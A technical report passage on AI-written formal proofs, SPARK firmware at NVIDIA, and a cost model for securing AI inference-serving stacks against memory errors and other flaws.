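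The theorems are about compiled RISC-V machine code, not C source code. This takes the C compiler out of the trusted base, and one model of the processor works for programs written in any language. The trusted base still includes that model and a model of how Linux responds to a program's requests. Both models cover programs with a single thread, a fixed amount of memory and all their library code in one file.

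### The proofs and the bugs

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports a total of about 180 million lines of proof. The proof for one binary with 18,000 instructions took about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction.

cJSON, a small library for reading JSON data, shows where all these lines come from. The proof has about 630,000 lines for 391 lines of C, or roughly 1,600 lines of proof per line of code, compared with 19 for seL4. Only a tenth of the proof is about cJSON itself. Most of the rest presumably covers the C standard library and other code in the same binary, so proofs about other programs could reuse much of it. The length also matters less than it did for seL4, because no person has to write or read the proof.

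While working on the proofs, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was CVE-2026-56132, a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML parser. Some of the bugs had gone unnoticed for years, which suggests that when fuzzing finds no bugs, this is weaker evidence that the code is safe than many developers assume.

AI-written fixes need checking too. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious flaws under various conditions. The models rarely fixed a flaw completely. They often repaired only some of the vulnerable paths, and sometimes changed the program's behaviour in subtle ways.

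A no-crash proof catches the first kind of mistake in any code reachable from the entry point, because the patched program has to satisfy the theorem on every input. It can't catch the second kind, so a patch that made an image decoder reject every file would pass.

The figure of 239 isn't a success rate. Anthropic is also publishing specifications for programs that Claude couldn't prove and proofs for programs that needed no code changes, and it has invited others to check the work.

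### Proving that the output is right

Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, conforms to RFC 1950, the format's published standard. This is a stronger kind of result because it also rules out a decompressor that returns the wrong bytes without crashing. It also helps that people wrote the standard long before the experiment.

Python has no official mathematical specification, so anyone who wants to prove a Python interpreter correct has to write one. In another part of the study, Claude wrote an interpreter in Rust for a subset of Python and used Verus to prove that it matched a formal description of how CPython, the standard interpreter, behaves. To check the interpreter against CPython itself, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both. The results agreed 99.95% of the time, and OpenNET reports that the roughly 850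 disagreements were known edge cases.

### Testing the $134 million estimate

Secondary reports of the study put the price of proofs for OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, at about $220,000. OpenSSL has roughly half a million lines of C, so that is about 44 cents a line, compared with the earlier estimate of $3 a line for porting Bun to Rust. This comparison is too favorable to the proofs, because a port replaces all of the code, while a fuzz test usually reaches only part of it.

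The same reports give an estimate of $134 million for proving most of the machine code in the Nix collection of more than 100,000 software packages. Spread over 100,000 packages, that is $1,340 each, about 1/164 of the price for OpenSSL.

Part of this gap is reasonable, because most packages are much smaller than OpenSSL and many contain no machine code of their own. Reusing proofs also helps, but if cJSON is typical, it saves at most 90% of the work on a small library and less on a large one.

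The estimate also assumes that the amount of proof per dollar will keep doubling on trend. If it fell four doublings behind, the cost would be 16 times as high, or about $2.1 billion. Many packages also lack fuzz tests, so somebody would have to write their entry points, and the current model doesn't cover multithreaded programs at all. The $220,000 figure is therefore a much better basis for a budget than the $134 million one.

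### Signal's encryption on Arm

Most servers use x86 or Arm processors, not RISC-V. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's proofs about 64-bit Arm code from libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. One AI agent drafts specifications with human guidance. Other agents then write proofs on their own, and the system accepts a proof only if the proof assistant Lean confirms that it proves the approved specification.

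The theorems cover much more than crashes, including forward secrecy (someone who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages) and post-compromise security (a conversation can become secure again after a theft). libsignal is written mostly in Rust, but the Rust compiler can't guarantee either property.

According to the paper, the agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, but *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) gives the figure as "over three million". *Шифрование Signal прошло математическую проверку Google. Но вопросы к безопасности остались* (Antipov, 2026) puts the code at 560 KB. Each Arm instruction takes 4 bytes, so 6.5 million lines works out to about 46 lines of proof per instruction, not far from the 33 in the RISC-V work.

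The proofs apply to a test program built around libsignal's code for one-to-one conversations (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026). They leave out group chats, the phone apps, key generation and side channels, among other things, according to VPNLab's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026). The work found no new flaws in the code it covered.

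### A first proof on x86

x86 is harder because its instruction set is more complicated, and so is glibc, the C library that most Linux servers use. The RISC-V proofs used a simpler library called musl. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, compares the two libraries' functions for checking whether two strings are equal. musl's version has 14 instructions on RISC-V, while the one glibc chose on the test machine has 316.

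The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 started work in mid-September 2026 and by the end of October had a Lean proof covering every run of a small x86 program, from the moment Linux starts it until it exits. The theorem guarantees how the program ends if it gets through glibc's start-up code, but it allows a crash before that. It also assumes a particular processor model and that requests to Linux for memory never fail.

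This is much less than formally verifying an image decoder on an ordinary cloud machine. But the team did it in about six weeks, so the lack of x86 proofs may be temporary.

### Production C++ in a blockchain client

PyTorch's core is written in C++, and the closest example of AI-assisted proof for production C++ comes from Category Labs, which develops software for the Monad blockchain. Its engineers use Rocq to verify the parts of the code they consider riskiest.

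Monad accepts transactions before running them, so it must ensure that each sender will still be able to pay the fee. In July 2025 the engineers spent four person-weeks proving this by hand for a mathematical model of the design. At $150 an hour, that is about $24,000. They think AI agents could now do more than 95% of the proof and cut the time to less than a week.

A bug got into the C++ code despite the proof. Monad runs transactions in parallel, using account balances that may be out of date, and later checks whether any differences from the correct balances matter. One function read a balance without recording that it depended on the exact value. This crashed a node on the test network, but only because events happened in an unusual order. The engineers later proved that the C++ function matches the model, and they say this proof would have caught the bug.

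Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't find this bug when the engineers gave it the C++ code and the design document. It found the bug, without completing a proof, when they gave it the formal specification and asked for a counterexample. The engineers also report that agents sometimes spend days trying to prove a false statement, but find a counterexample immediately when asked for one. Looking for counterexamples first therefore takes little effort and can prevent wasted work.

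These trials are too few to give a success rate, but VeruSAGE, a benchmark from 2025, provides one for Rust. It has 849 proof tasks from eight systems verified with Verus, and the best combination of model and agent completed more than 80% of them. Today's models would probably do better, but the tasks came with specifications that people had already written, so they leave out much of the difficulty of verifying software.

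### Proofs of the wrong statement

An AI can write a correct proof of something useless. Consider this specification for a KV cache allocator.

```text
requires   free blocks > total blocks
ensures    no two requests share a block
```

The specification is vacuous because its precondition can never be true. Every allocator satisfies it, including one that gives block 17 to every caller.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that AI agents can easily produce proofs like this. Their company, Runtime Verification, sells verification services, but they cite other people's experiments. In one, researchers gave an AI tool the deliberately false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the right answer is 45). The tool translated the claim into Lean but made x a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the Lean version was provable.

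In another cited study, 89.5% of an agent's Lean statements compiled, but only 60.5% faithfully expressed the original mathematics. AI-written specifications for Verus had similar problems, and AI judges missed a quarter of the failures.

The mathematical model of a program can also be wrong. Researchers asked Claude to model how Etcd, a distributed database, keeps copies of its data consistent. Claude essentially reproduced a model from a well-known research paper. The result passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Such descriptions by leading AI models scored almost 100% for syntax and about 46% for matching the real program.

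These objections apply less to the Anthropic and Theorem study than to most AI-written proofs. Its specifications come from existing fuzz tests, and its theorems are about the actual machine code, so Claude couldn't leave out an awkward part of the program. People approved the specifications for Signal, but the trusted specifications and processor model there total about 26,000 lines, more than five times the length of seL4's specification, and a mistake anywhere in them could undermine the result.

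*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (El Louadi, 2026) measures the same problem in ten AI-written results in mathematics and computer science. The proofs total 20.6 MB, but people need to check only the 55.6 KB of statements. However, those statements include 218 newly written definitions, so a reviewer can't rely on other experts having already examined them. Four weeks after publication, experts were still arguing about whether one of the ten formal statements meant what its publisher claimed.

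### A buffer overflow underneath a verified program

A fuzzer running on a version of zlib verified in Lean found a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run. The runtime was in the trusted base, so the proof about zlib was still valid, but an overflow in the runtime can be as useful to an attacker as one in zlib itself.

Proofs about a complete binary also cover such supporting code. Keles (2026, *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*) accepts that these proofs remove the compiler from the trusted base but thinks the remaining base is still huge, because the models of the processor and Linux could both be wrong. Keles also objects to calling any program "formally verified" without listing the properties proved. Readers used to assume that specialists had chosen meaningful properties and that other experts had reviewed them. AI now produces far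 more proofs than those experts can review.

Keles is optimistic about verification overall, and notes that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind state their assumptions. Buyers should ask suppliers to state theirs too, because a claim like "Our image decoder is formally verified" could mean anything from no crashes in one test program to correct output for every valid file.

### Proving old code instead of rewriting it

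If AI can prove that existing C and C++ code has no memory errors, there is less reason to rewrite it in Rust. *To save software engineering from LLMs, we need a mainstream verifiable language* (Hansen, 2026) recommends verifying existing code where possible and rewriting the rest.

A proof leaves a working program almost unchanged, so it avoids most of the regressions that a port can introduce. It also adds no run-time checks, and it rules out unexpected crashes, while Rust does not. Image decoders and similar libraries suit this approach because they change slowly.

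Rust's main advantage is that its protection continues when the code changes, whereas a verified binary's proof has to be repaired for every new release. That may be manageable for a decoder with a few releases a year, but Rust looks much more practical for code that changes as often as vLLM's.

A proof about a RISC-V binary doesn't carry over to an x86 binary compiled from the same C source. If the source contains undefined behaviour, one compiler may produce harmless code while another produces a vulnerability. Today's RISC-V proofs therefore give an operator of x86 servers no guarantee, though the operator still benefits from the bug fixes, which apply to every processor.

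Most of vLLM's recorded flaws are neither memory errors nor crashes, so proving that the code cannot crash would not rule them out. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic bugs rarely cause failures that automated tools can detect. Finding these bugs, or proving that there are none, requires a statement of what the program should do.

### What an inference server still needs

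| Part of the server | Closest AI-written proof | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Image decoders and file readers | The 239 OSS-Fuzz entry points | Proofs for x86 or Arm binaries with dynamically linked libraries |
| C++ tensor code | Functions in the Monad client | Proofs for a much larger codebase |
| Python scheduler | The interpreter for a subset of Python | The rest of Python, its compiled extensions and the scheduler itself |
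| Communication between threads | An x86 program with up to 64 threads | Proofs for code that wasn't designed to be verified |
| GPU kernels | None of these projects | A model of the GPU and a rule for acceptable rounding |

The program with 64 threads comes from *FizzBuzz at the Frontier* (Gopinathan, 2026). AI agents wrote 1,053 lines of assembly code for FizzBuzz, a counting game, and proved in Lean that every byte of output is correct. The program produced 334 GB a second on its slowest run, compared with a human record of 224 GB a second on older hardware. FizzBuzz is trivial, but the result shows that agents can prove properties of multithreaded code when they design the program and its proof together. An existing inference server would be harder to verify because its threads share far more data.

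Python is a bigger obstacle than it looks, because even a verified interpreter would show only that a scheduler's Python code runs as written, including any mistakes. The scheduler would still need its own specification, and verifying a Rust version of its cache manager with Verus would probably be easier.

A machine-code proof of a GPU kernel would need a precise model of the GPU's instructions and of how thousands of threads share memory. NVIDIA publishes detailed documentation for PTX, an intermediate language, but its closed-source software translates PTX into the instructions the GPU runs. Unless NVIDIA provides a model of those instructions, or researchers build one, that translator has to stay in the trusted base.

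Cryptography provides an encouraging precedent for proving highly optimised code correct. Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental library written entirely by AI, includes assembly code for six processor families. Lean proofs show that its cryptographic routines give the right results and that their running time doesn't depend on secret data. If someone builds a suitable formal model of a GPU, agents could try many fast versions of an attention kernel and keep only those proved correct.

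## NVIDIA's case report on SPARK

NVIDIA has used SPARK, a language designed for proving programs correct, in some of its GPU firmware since 2019. The serving stack in many data centres therefore probably already includes some formally verified code. Most of the public evidence comes from AdaCore, the company that sells the SPARK tools, and it includes no count of flaws before or after the switch to SPARK.

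### How SPARK works

SPARK is a subset of Ada, a language dating from the 1980s for aircraft, railways and other critical systems. SPARK leaves out Ada features that make proof impractical. In 2017 these included all explicit pointers (AdaCore and Thales, *Implementation Guidance for the Adoption of SPARK*, 2017), but SPARK has supported safe pointers since 2020 (Moy, *When the RISC-V ISA is the Weakest Link*, 2021).

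Programmers attach contracts to their code, and a tool called GNATprove proves them with automatic solvers, much as Verus does. Contracts are ordinary Ada expressions, so the compiler can also turn them into run-time checks. A team can therefore test a contract before trying to prove it, or prove some parts of a program and test the rest.

AdaCore and Thales, a French defence and electronics company, define five levels of assurance. Each level includes the guarantees of the levels below it.

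| Level | Guarantee | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| Stone | The code follows SPARK's rules | A step on the way to Bronze |
| Bronze | No reads of uninitialised data and no unintended use of global data | As much code as possible |
| Silver | No run-time errors | The default for critical code |
| Gold | Chosen key properties hold | Code with specific safety or security requirements |
| Platinum | The code meets a complete specification | Not recommended for beginners |

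### One procedure at five levels

This procedure copies a message into a buffer, as firmware might do when a request arrives from the host computer.

```ada
type Byte  is mod 256;
type Bytes is array (Positive range <>) of Byte;

procedure Copy (Dest : out Bytes; Src : in Bytes) is
begin
   for I in Src'Range loop
      Dest (I) := Src (I);
   end loop;
end Copy;
```

The code is valid SPARK, so it has reached the Stone level, but a long message would still run past the end of the buffer, as in the earlier `store` example.

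At the Bronze level, GNATprove warns that `Dest` might not be fully initialised. A short message would leave old data in the rest of the buffer, so the programmer clears the buffer first. The programmer can also add `Global => null` to state that the procedure uses no global variables, and GNATprove checks this.

At Silver, GNATprove warns that the index in `Dest (I)` might be out of range. The programmer adds a precondition that the message fits in the buffer, and GNATprove then requires proof that the precondition holds at every call to `Copy`. The code that receives messages from outside therefore has to compare each message's length with the buffer's.

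For Gold, the programmer might choose the property that no old data remains after the message.

```ada
Post => (for all I in Dest'Range => (if I > Src'Last then Dest (I) = 0))
```

A procedure that filled the whole buffer with zeros would satisfy this. Platinum rules that out by specifying every byte.

```ada
procedure Copy (Dest : out Bytes; Src : in Bytes)
with
  Global => null,                                               -- Bronze
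  Pre    => Dest'First = Src'First and Src'Last <= Dest'Last,   -- Silver
  Post   => (for all I in Dest'Range =>                         -- Platinum
               Dest (I) = (if I in Src'Range then Src (I) else 0))
is
begin
   Dest := (others => 0);                                       -- Bronze
   for I in Src'Range loop
      Dest (I) := Src (I);
      pragma Loop_Invariant
        (for all J in Dest'Range =>
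           Dest (J) = (if J in Src'First .. I then Src (J) else 0));
   end loop;
end Copy;
```

The loop invariant states that the bytes copied so far match the message and all the others are zero.

Even a Platinum proof has the usual gaps. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) lists side channels and specification mistakes, and Moy adds running time and memory exhaustion.

### From two C programs to GPU firmware

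AdaCore's *Adoption of SPARK Ushers in a New Era in Security-Critical Software Development* explains why NVIDIA looked for an alternative to C. Firmware is expensive to update once a chip has shipped, and NVIDIA's managers could never tell from testing when they had found enough bugs. The security team suggested that the company stop using C.

In the last quarter of 2018, a small team at NVIDIA tried converting two C programs to SPARK. One was a root of trust, which other security processors rely on to check their software. The other resized protected regions of memory. The team converted nearly all the code in three months, and by the end NVIDIA had five developers trained in SPARK. If all five worked full time for those three months, the trial took 1.25 person-years, or about $375,000 at the earlier rate of $300,000 a year. AdaCore doesn't give the number of lines, so we can't compare the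 cost per line with that of seL4 or Bun.

The evidence on speed comes from one engineer, Cameron Buschardt, who compared new SPARK modules with equivalent ones in C. The machine code was almost identical, and Buschardt saw no difference in performance. The proofs covered all the required properties, so the build could leave out run-time checks.

The evidence on how much effort SPARK requires is also informal. James Xu, who manages GPU software security, had expected it to double development time, but called the effect "a minor annoyance" for small, well-isolated components. Buschardt's first attempts to prove more complicated algorithms were "disastrous".

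By the second quarter of 2022, more than 50 NVIDIA developers had trained in SPARK. They used it for parts of the boot ROM (the first code a chip runs), integrity checks on the GPU's firmware image, and parts of an isolation kernel, which keeps programs on a control processor separate from each other. AdaCore's *Proving Safety at Scale* (2025), which summarises a more recent NVIDIA talk, reports that each chipset contains 10 to 40 RISC-V control cores and that NVIDIA had shipped more than a billion of these cores by 2024. Only selected modules have proofs, and engineers can still call C or assembly code from SPARK.

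### Generating the attestation code

Attestation lets a host check a GPU's identity and firmware before sending it confidential data. SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model) is an industry standard for the messages involved. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a study of NVIDIA's confidential computing on the H100, the driver and a control processor on the GPU use SPDM to agree on a secret. They use this secret to derive the keys that protect data travelling between the customer's virtual machine and the GPU.

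SPDM messages are hard to read safely because some fields are present only when others have certain values. AdaCore's *Using RecordFlux and SPARK to Implement SPDM for Secure Computing* (2023) describes how engineers handled this with RecordFlux, a language for specifying message formats and protocols. RecordFlux's tools generate SPARK code from the specification.

```text
Tag = 1      Length and Value follow; Length gives the size of Value
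Tag = 3      nothing follows
other tags   invalid message
```

GNATprove showed that the SPDM library's code has no run-time errors and reads optional fields only when they are valid. Carelessly written C code might read a length from a message with tag 3, where that field isn't valid, and use whatever bytes were there.

RecordFlux generated 135,000 lines of SPARK from about 3,000 lines of hand-written message specifications. The protocol code takes up less than 35 KB on a 64-bit RISC-V processor. Because GNATprove checks the generated code, a bug in RecordFlux can't introduce a buffer overflow unnoticed. Such a bug could still make the code send the wrong reply, so tests against another SPDM implementation were also necessary.

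The library covers only part of SPDM version 1.1. AdaCore reported that NVIDIA would add the library to its firmware but named no products, so the H100 may use different code.

### A published process for cars

Elektor's *Ada and SPARK enter the automotive ISO-26262 market with NVIDIA* (2025) announced a free guide to using SPARK under ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics. The guide came from NVIDIA's work on DRIVE OS, its operating system for autonomous vehicles, and covers software up to ASIL D, the standard's strictest level. Another company, Zenseact, said in Just Auto's *Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASIL)* that C++ was too complex to be practical at the two strictest levels.

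NVIDIA and AdaCore warn that the guide doesn't describe their current internal processes. TÜV SÜD, a certification company, reviewed the first version but doesn't promise to accept software that follows it. The guide also doesn't cover concurrency or converting C code, so it would be little help to a team moving a GPU driver to SPARK.

### How much the case report proves

AdaCore's case study is marketing material, and a later version includes a link to request pricing. That version also contains another customer's summary, left in by mistake, and attributes one of Xu's quotations to a different engineer. These errors suggest that nobody checked the new version closely, though they don't make the account false.

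A bigger problem is the lack of a comparison. NVIDIA chose which components to convert, and nobody has published how many flaws they had before and after conversion. Security Point Break's *Resilience and Secure by Design Are Replacing Patch and Pray* (2025) lists memory tagging and control-flow integrity among the other defences NVIDIA added to its control processors. A fall in successful attacks on the firmware therefore couldn't be credited to SPARK alone.

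Xu's claim that about 70% of common CVEs "simply can't occur in SPARK" is also a poor guide to other layers of the serving stack. The equivalent figure for vLLM's recorded flaws is at most about 25%, counting both memory errors and crashes.

NVIDIA's spending is stronger evidence for SPARK than its managers' praise. The number of trained developers grew tenfold in under four years, and NVIDIA's engineers were still recommending SPARK in 2025. NVIDIA evidently found the extra effort acceptable for the components it chose, but an operator can't tell from this how much risk the proofs removed.

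### What security researchers found

At the DEF CON hacker conference in 2021, Adam Zabrocki and Alex Matrosov described an attempt to break NVIDIA's SPARK firmware. According to Moy, who works for AdaCore, they found a weakness in the RISC-V instruction set instead. RISC-V International's *Glitching RISC-V chips* (2021) describes the weakness as an ambiguous definition of one register, which could help an attacker with physical access to the chip. This is mildly encouraging evidence for SPARK, but it was NVIDIA's own exercise, and one failed search can't show that the firmware has no flaws.

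Memory errors have continued to appear in other NVIDIA firmware. In November 2025, NVIDIA disclosed 14 flaws in DGX Spark, a small AI computer not named after the SPARK language. GCVE's *CVE-2025-33189* (2025) describes an out-of-bounds write in its SROOT firmware, and BeyondMachines lists a null-pointer error in the same firmware. NVIDIA credits its own offensive security team with finding both. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47626* (2026) records another out-of-bounds write, in the computer's system firmware, with a severity score of 8.2. NVIDIA credits Matrosov with finding it.

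A Silver-level proof would rule out all three of these errors, so the code was presumably either in another language or in SPARK without a complete proof, unless one of the proof's assumptions failed. NVIDIA's use of SPARK in some firmware doesn't guarantee that the rest is free of such errors.

Attackers can also bypass the firmware. The Hacker News reports that researchers in the GPUBreach study used bit flips in GPU memory and memory-safety bugs in NVIDIA's driver to take full control of the host.

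### Matching the level to the risk

SPARK's levels let a team put the most effort into the code where a mistake would do the most harm. *Climbing the Software Assurance Ladder*, by Dross, Foliard and colleagues, describes how the engineering company Altran does this. Altran uses Silver by default for nearly all SPARK code, may stop at Bronze for the least critical software, and reserves Platinum for the most critical.

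Levels can also differ within one program. In a system called SHOLIS, Altran's engineers proved the most critical parts correct and took the less critical parts only to the Silver level. They used contracts on global data to show that the less critical code couldn't interfere with the rest.

Trials at Thales give a rough idea of the cost. At $150 an hour, an eight-hour day costs $1,200.

| Task | Effort | Approximate cost |
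|---|---|---|
| Taking 7,000 lines of control software to Silver | Less than 1 person-day | Under 17 cents a line |
| Taking a few hundred lines of data-conversion code to Silver | Less than half a person-day | Under $2 a line, assuming 300 lines |
| Proving one Gold property about buffer overflows | 2 person-days | $2,400 |

These programs were already in Ada, and SPARK specialists helped, so a team starting with C should expect the work to take more effort. In one trial, engineers couldn't convert a 300,000-line program to valid SPARK in the five person-days available. In another, writing contracts for a numerical routine of fewer than ten lines took about ten times as long as setting up tests, and the contract was as complicated as the code. Thales decided not to pursue Gold for numerical code, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to prove tensor libraries this way.

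AI agents should reduce the effort. *The Prover Is the Judge* describes agents that write SPARK code and use GNATprove's error messages to fix it until the proofs and tests pass. As with other AI-written proofs, people still need to check the contracts.

### Why firmware is a better fit than a server

A company can spread the cost of proving firmware over many chips. RISC-V International reports that NVIDIA uses one software stack, including the same separation kernel, for more than 30 control applications. Even at $276 a line, the estimated cost of repeating the seL4 project, proving 10,000 lines would cost $2.8 million, or about 0.3 cents per core for a billion cores.

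Firmware is also easier to specify and keep stable. SPDM has a published standard, and the boot ROM can't change after manufacture. The SPDM library avoids dynamic memory allocation, so its developers don't need to prove that it never runs out of heap memory.

An inference server allocates memory constantly, and its code changes so often that SPARK contracts would be as hard to maintain as other proofs. SPARK also can't verify CUDA code, and floating-point arithmetic is often hard for its solvers. The work might still be worthwhile for a message parser or a cache allocator.

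### Silver compared with safe Rust

Safe Rust and SPARK at Silver both prevent memory errors, but they treat other failures differently.

| Mistake | Safe Rust | SPARK at Silver |
|---|---|---|
| Array index out of range | Program stops | Proved impossible |
| Division by zero | Program stops | Proved impossible |
| Signed integer overflow | Program stops or the number wraps around, depending on build settings | Proved impossible |
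| Running out of memory | Usually stops the program | Not covered |
| Wrong result without a run-time error | Not covered | Not covered |

Silver requires more work because a SPARK programmer may need to write preconditions and loop invariants to prove that an index is valid, while a Rust programmer can write `dest[i]` and leave the check to the compiler. If the solvers can't prove a check, the programmer can mark it as justified, but that judgement becomes part of the trusted base. Rust programmers who want a similar guarantee can use Kani or Verus on selected functions.

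Rust's run-time checks are useful when a proof's assumptions turn out to be wrong. GNATprove can't check C code that calls `Copy`. If that code passed a message that was too long, and the SPARK build had no run-time checks, `Copy` would write past the buffer as a C program would. A Rust version would stop, provided the C code gave it the correct lengths. SPARK teams can avoid this by keeping run-time checks where C calls SPARK. Where SPARK calls C, NVIDIA's engineers test that the C function meets its contract.

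The choice between Rust and SPARK depends largely on what happens when the program stops. A failed check in a boot ROM could leave a GPU unable to start, and no software update could repair the ROM. An inference server can usually restart within minutes, so Rust's guarantee, which takes less work to achieve, is enough for most of its CPU code. But an attacker could crash the server again after each restart, so it may be worth bringing the code that reads customers' files up to SPARK's Silver level.

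## Expert surveys and a cost model

Nobody has measured assurance per dollar for a serving stack, so choosing between these methods depends partly on expert opinion and rough arithmetic. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that security leaders ranked formal verification ninth in importance and outside the top six for cost-effectiveness. A simple cost model also ranks cheap fixes first, but the order changes with the cost of proofs and the kinds of flaw attackers exploit.

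### What security leaders rank highest

Gekker's team interviewed more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society, and then held a workshop. The leaders ranked a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI first in importance, confidential computing fourth and AI techniques for writing more secure code fifth. Formal verification of security properties ranked ninth. It covers provable ways to stop specific dangerous actions by AI, such as copying data out without permission, so it overlaps only partly with proving an image decoder safe.

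The top three for cost-effectiveness were a shared collection of security guidance, specifications for expert attack exercises, and playbooks for responding to incidents. These are mostly documents, so they cost little, and none changes the serving software.

Some of the authors have a financial interest in the results. Three work for Irregular, a company that sells attack exercises and helped design the interviews. Another co-founded Watertight AI, which could gain from more interest in formal verification. RAND, a US research institute that also took part, asked independent reviewers to look for bias.

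According to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), RAND also looked more directly at the serving stack in a June study of whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure that AI runs on.

Small surveys give only a rough picture of expert opinion. If 60% of 20 randomly chosen experts preferred one measure, the margin of error would be about 21 percentage points. *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, 2020) had 130 participants, and a random sample of that size would cut the margin to about 8 points. But all 130 were experts in formal methods, so a larger sample of the same kind wouldn't show whether people outside the field agree.

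Surveys are still useful for learning what worries people who know about unpublished attacks and which obstacles they expect, but they can't show how often attackers exploit a type of flaw or what share of those flaws Rust removes. Opinions about proof also go out of date quickly. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, describes the AI models of late 2025 as a step change in writing proofs, so anyone surveyed before then was judging a much more expensive method.

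### RAND's design for a highly secure data centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes using proofs for a few critical parts of a data centre and strict separation for the rest. The design aims for Security Level 5, the highest of RAND's five levels for protecting AI models. Irregular explains that the top two levels are meant to defend against highly sophisticated attackers, including nation states.

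The design divides the system into separate realms and uses formally verified protocols for communication between them. Data diodes, hardware links that carry data in only one direction, limit what can leave each realm. An attacker who took over one part would therefore have few ways to send the weights out. The design also leaves out unnecessary features, so there is less code to prove correct.

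RAND thinks operators could build such a centre now with proven technology, and recommends starting with detailed design and prototypes. Because the centre would have limited connectivity, restricted physical access and fixed software, RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use.

If the software never changes, the operator also doesn't have to repair proofs. A commercial service can't freeze its software, but it could keep the code that connects its partitions small and stable.

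### Memory-safe languages or formal methods?

US government guidance favours memory-safe languages. *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, calls them "the most comprehensive mitigation" for memory-safety flaws. CISA wrote the guidance with the National Security Agency (NSA), which says that adopting these languages will directly improve software security (NSA, 2025).

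The agencies don't expect companies to replace everything. According to their guide, quoted in ITPro's *Want to build more secure software?*, other languages sometimes "remain practical necessities", for example in legacy systems and third-party libraries. SoS-VO's *NSA & CISA Urge Adoption of Memory‑Safe Languages to Prevent Critical Vulnerabilities* lists Python among the memory-safe languages, so an inference server written in Python could appear to follow the advice while depending on unsafe C++ and CUDA code.

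*Operationalizing a Cybersecurity Strategy for the United States* (Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky, 2026), written for the Atlantic Council, a think tank, recommends formal methods for companies where a cyberattack could cause a regional or national catastrophe. It calls memory-safe languages "an initial step along the formal methods spectrum" for companies that can't yet afford proofs.

As support, they cite Amazon, whose engineers learned TLA+, a language for describing and checking system designs, in two to three weeks. But checking a design is much easier than proving its code correct, and a later account from Amazon still lists a steep learning curve as a main barrier.

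In *Escaping the Quicksand*, Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod (2026) prefer to combine testing, specification and proof. They consider it infeasible to replace all existing C and C++, and expect other kinds of flaw to become more prominent once memory errors are under control. Developers can start by writing a specification as ordinary code and using it to check test results. For a KV cache, the check could run after every allocation and fail if two requests shared a block without permission. The check proves nothing about untested inputs, but a team can write it in an afternoon and later use the same rule as the basis for a proof.

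Donaldson is trying the more ambitious approach. After 12 years in formal methods, he moved to fuzzing because proofs were hard to scale. He now works on Keystone, a UK-funded project between Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL that will use AI and proof assistants to build formally verified infrastructure for serving language models. If Keystone publishes its costs, they will be far more relevant to inference servers than seL4's.

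### A formula for assurance per dollar

The disagreement is partly about costs and risks, which a simple formula can make explicit.

```text
                         T × Σ (r × h × s)
assurance per dollar  =  -----------------
                             C + T × M

r = successful attacks per year through one class of flaw
h = harm from each attack, in dollars
s = share of those attacks that the measure prevents
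C = cost of applying the measure
M = yearly cost of maintaining it, including any slowdown
T = years of use
```

The sum includes all classes of flaw. A result of 2 means each dollar spent removes two dollars of expected harm, so a measure with a result below 1 costs more than it saves.

The cost model uses an invented serving stack with 200,000 lines of Python, 200,000 of C++, 50,000 of CUDA and 50,000 of firmware. The stack runs on a fleet that costs $10 million a year. Every number in the next table is an assumption.

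| Class of flaw | Successful attacks per year | Harm from each | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory errors in C++ | 0.02 | $20 million | $400,000 |
| Memory errors in CUDA | 0.005 | $20 million | $100,000 |
| Memory errors in firmware | 0.005 | $20 million | $100,000 |
| Unsafe deserialization | 0.02 | $20 million | $400,000 |
| Broken authentication and request forgery | 0.04 | $5 million | $200,000 |
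| Exhaustion and crashes | 4 | $25,000 | $100,000 |
| KV cache blocks given to the wrong customer | 0.02 | $5 million | $100,000 |

The total is $1.4 million a year, and memory errors account for 43% of it. Deserialization flaws do as much harm per attack as memory errors because both can allow code execution.

The next table gives the cost and effect of each measure. A dagger (†) marks a new assumption, and the other figures come from earlier estimates.

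| Measure | Cost to apply | Upkeep per year | Attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login gateway, private ports and data-only messages | $30,000† | $10,000† | 75%† of deserialization, authentication and forgery |
| Hardened C++ | $30,000 | $15,000† | 40% of C++ memory errors |
| CHERI servers, if they were on sale | $120,000 | $83,000 | 70% of C++ memory errors |
| Rust port of the C++ | $600,000 | None† | 99% of C++ memory errors |
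| AI-written no-crash proofs for the C++ | $88,000 | $106,000† | 60%† of C++ memory errors |
| KV cache manager verified with Verus | $50,000† | $36,000 | 90%† of cache mix-ups |
| Firmware in SPARK at Silver level | $500,000† | $20,000† | 95%† of firmware memory errors |
| GPU kernels in safe Rust | $150,000† | $167,000 | 90%† of CUDA memory errors |
| Full proof of the C++ | $55 million | None† | All C++ memory errors |

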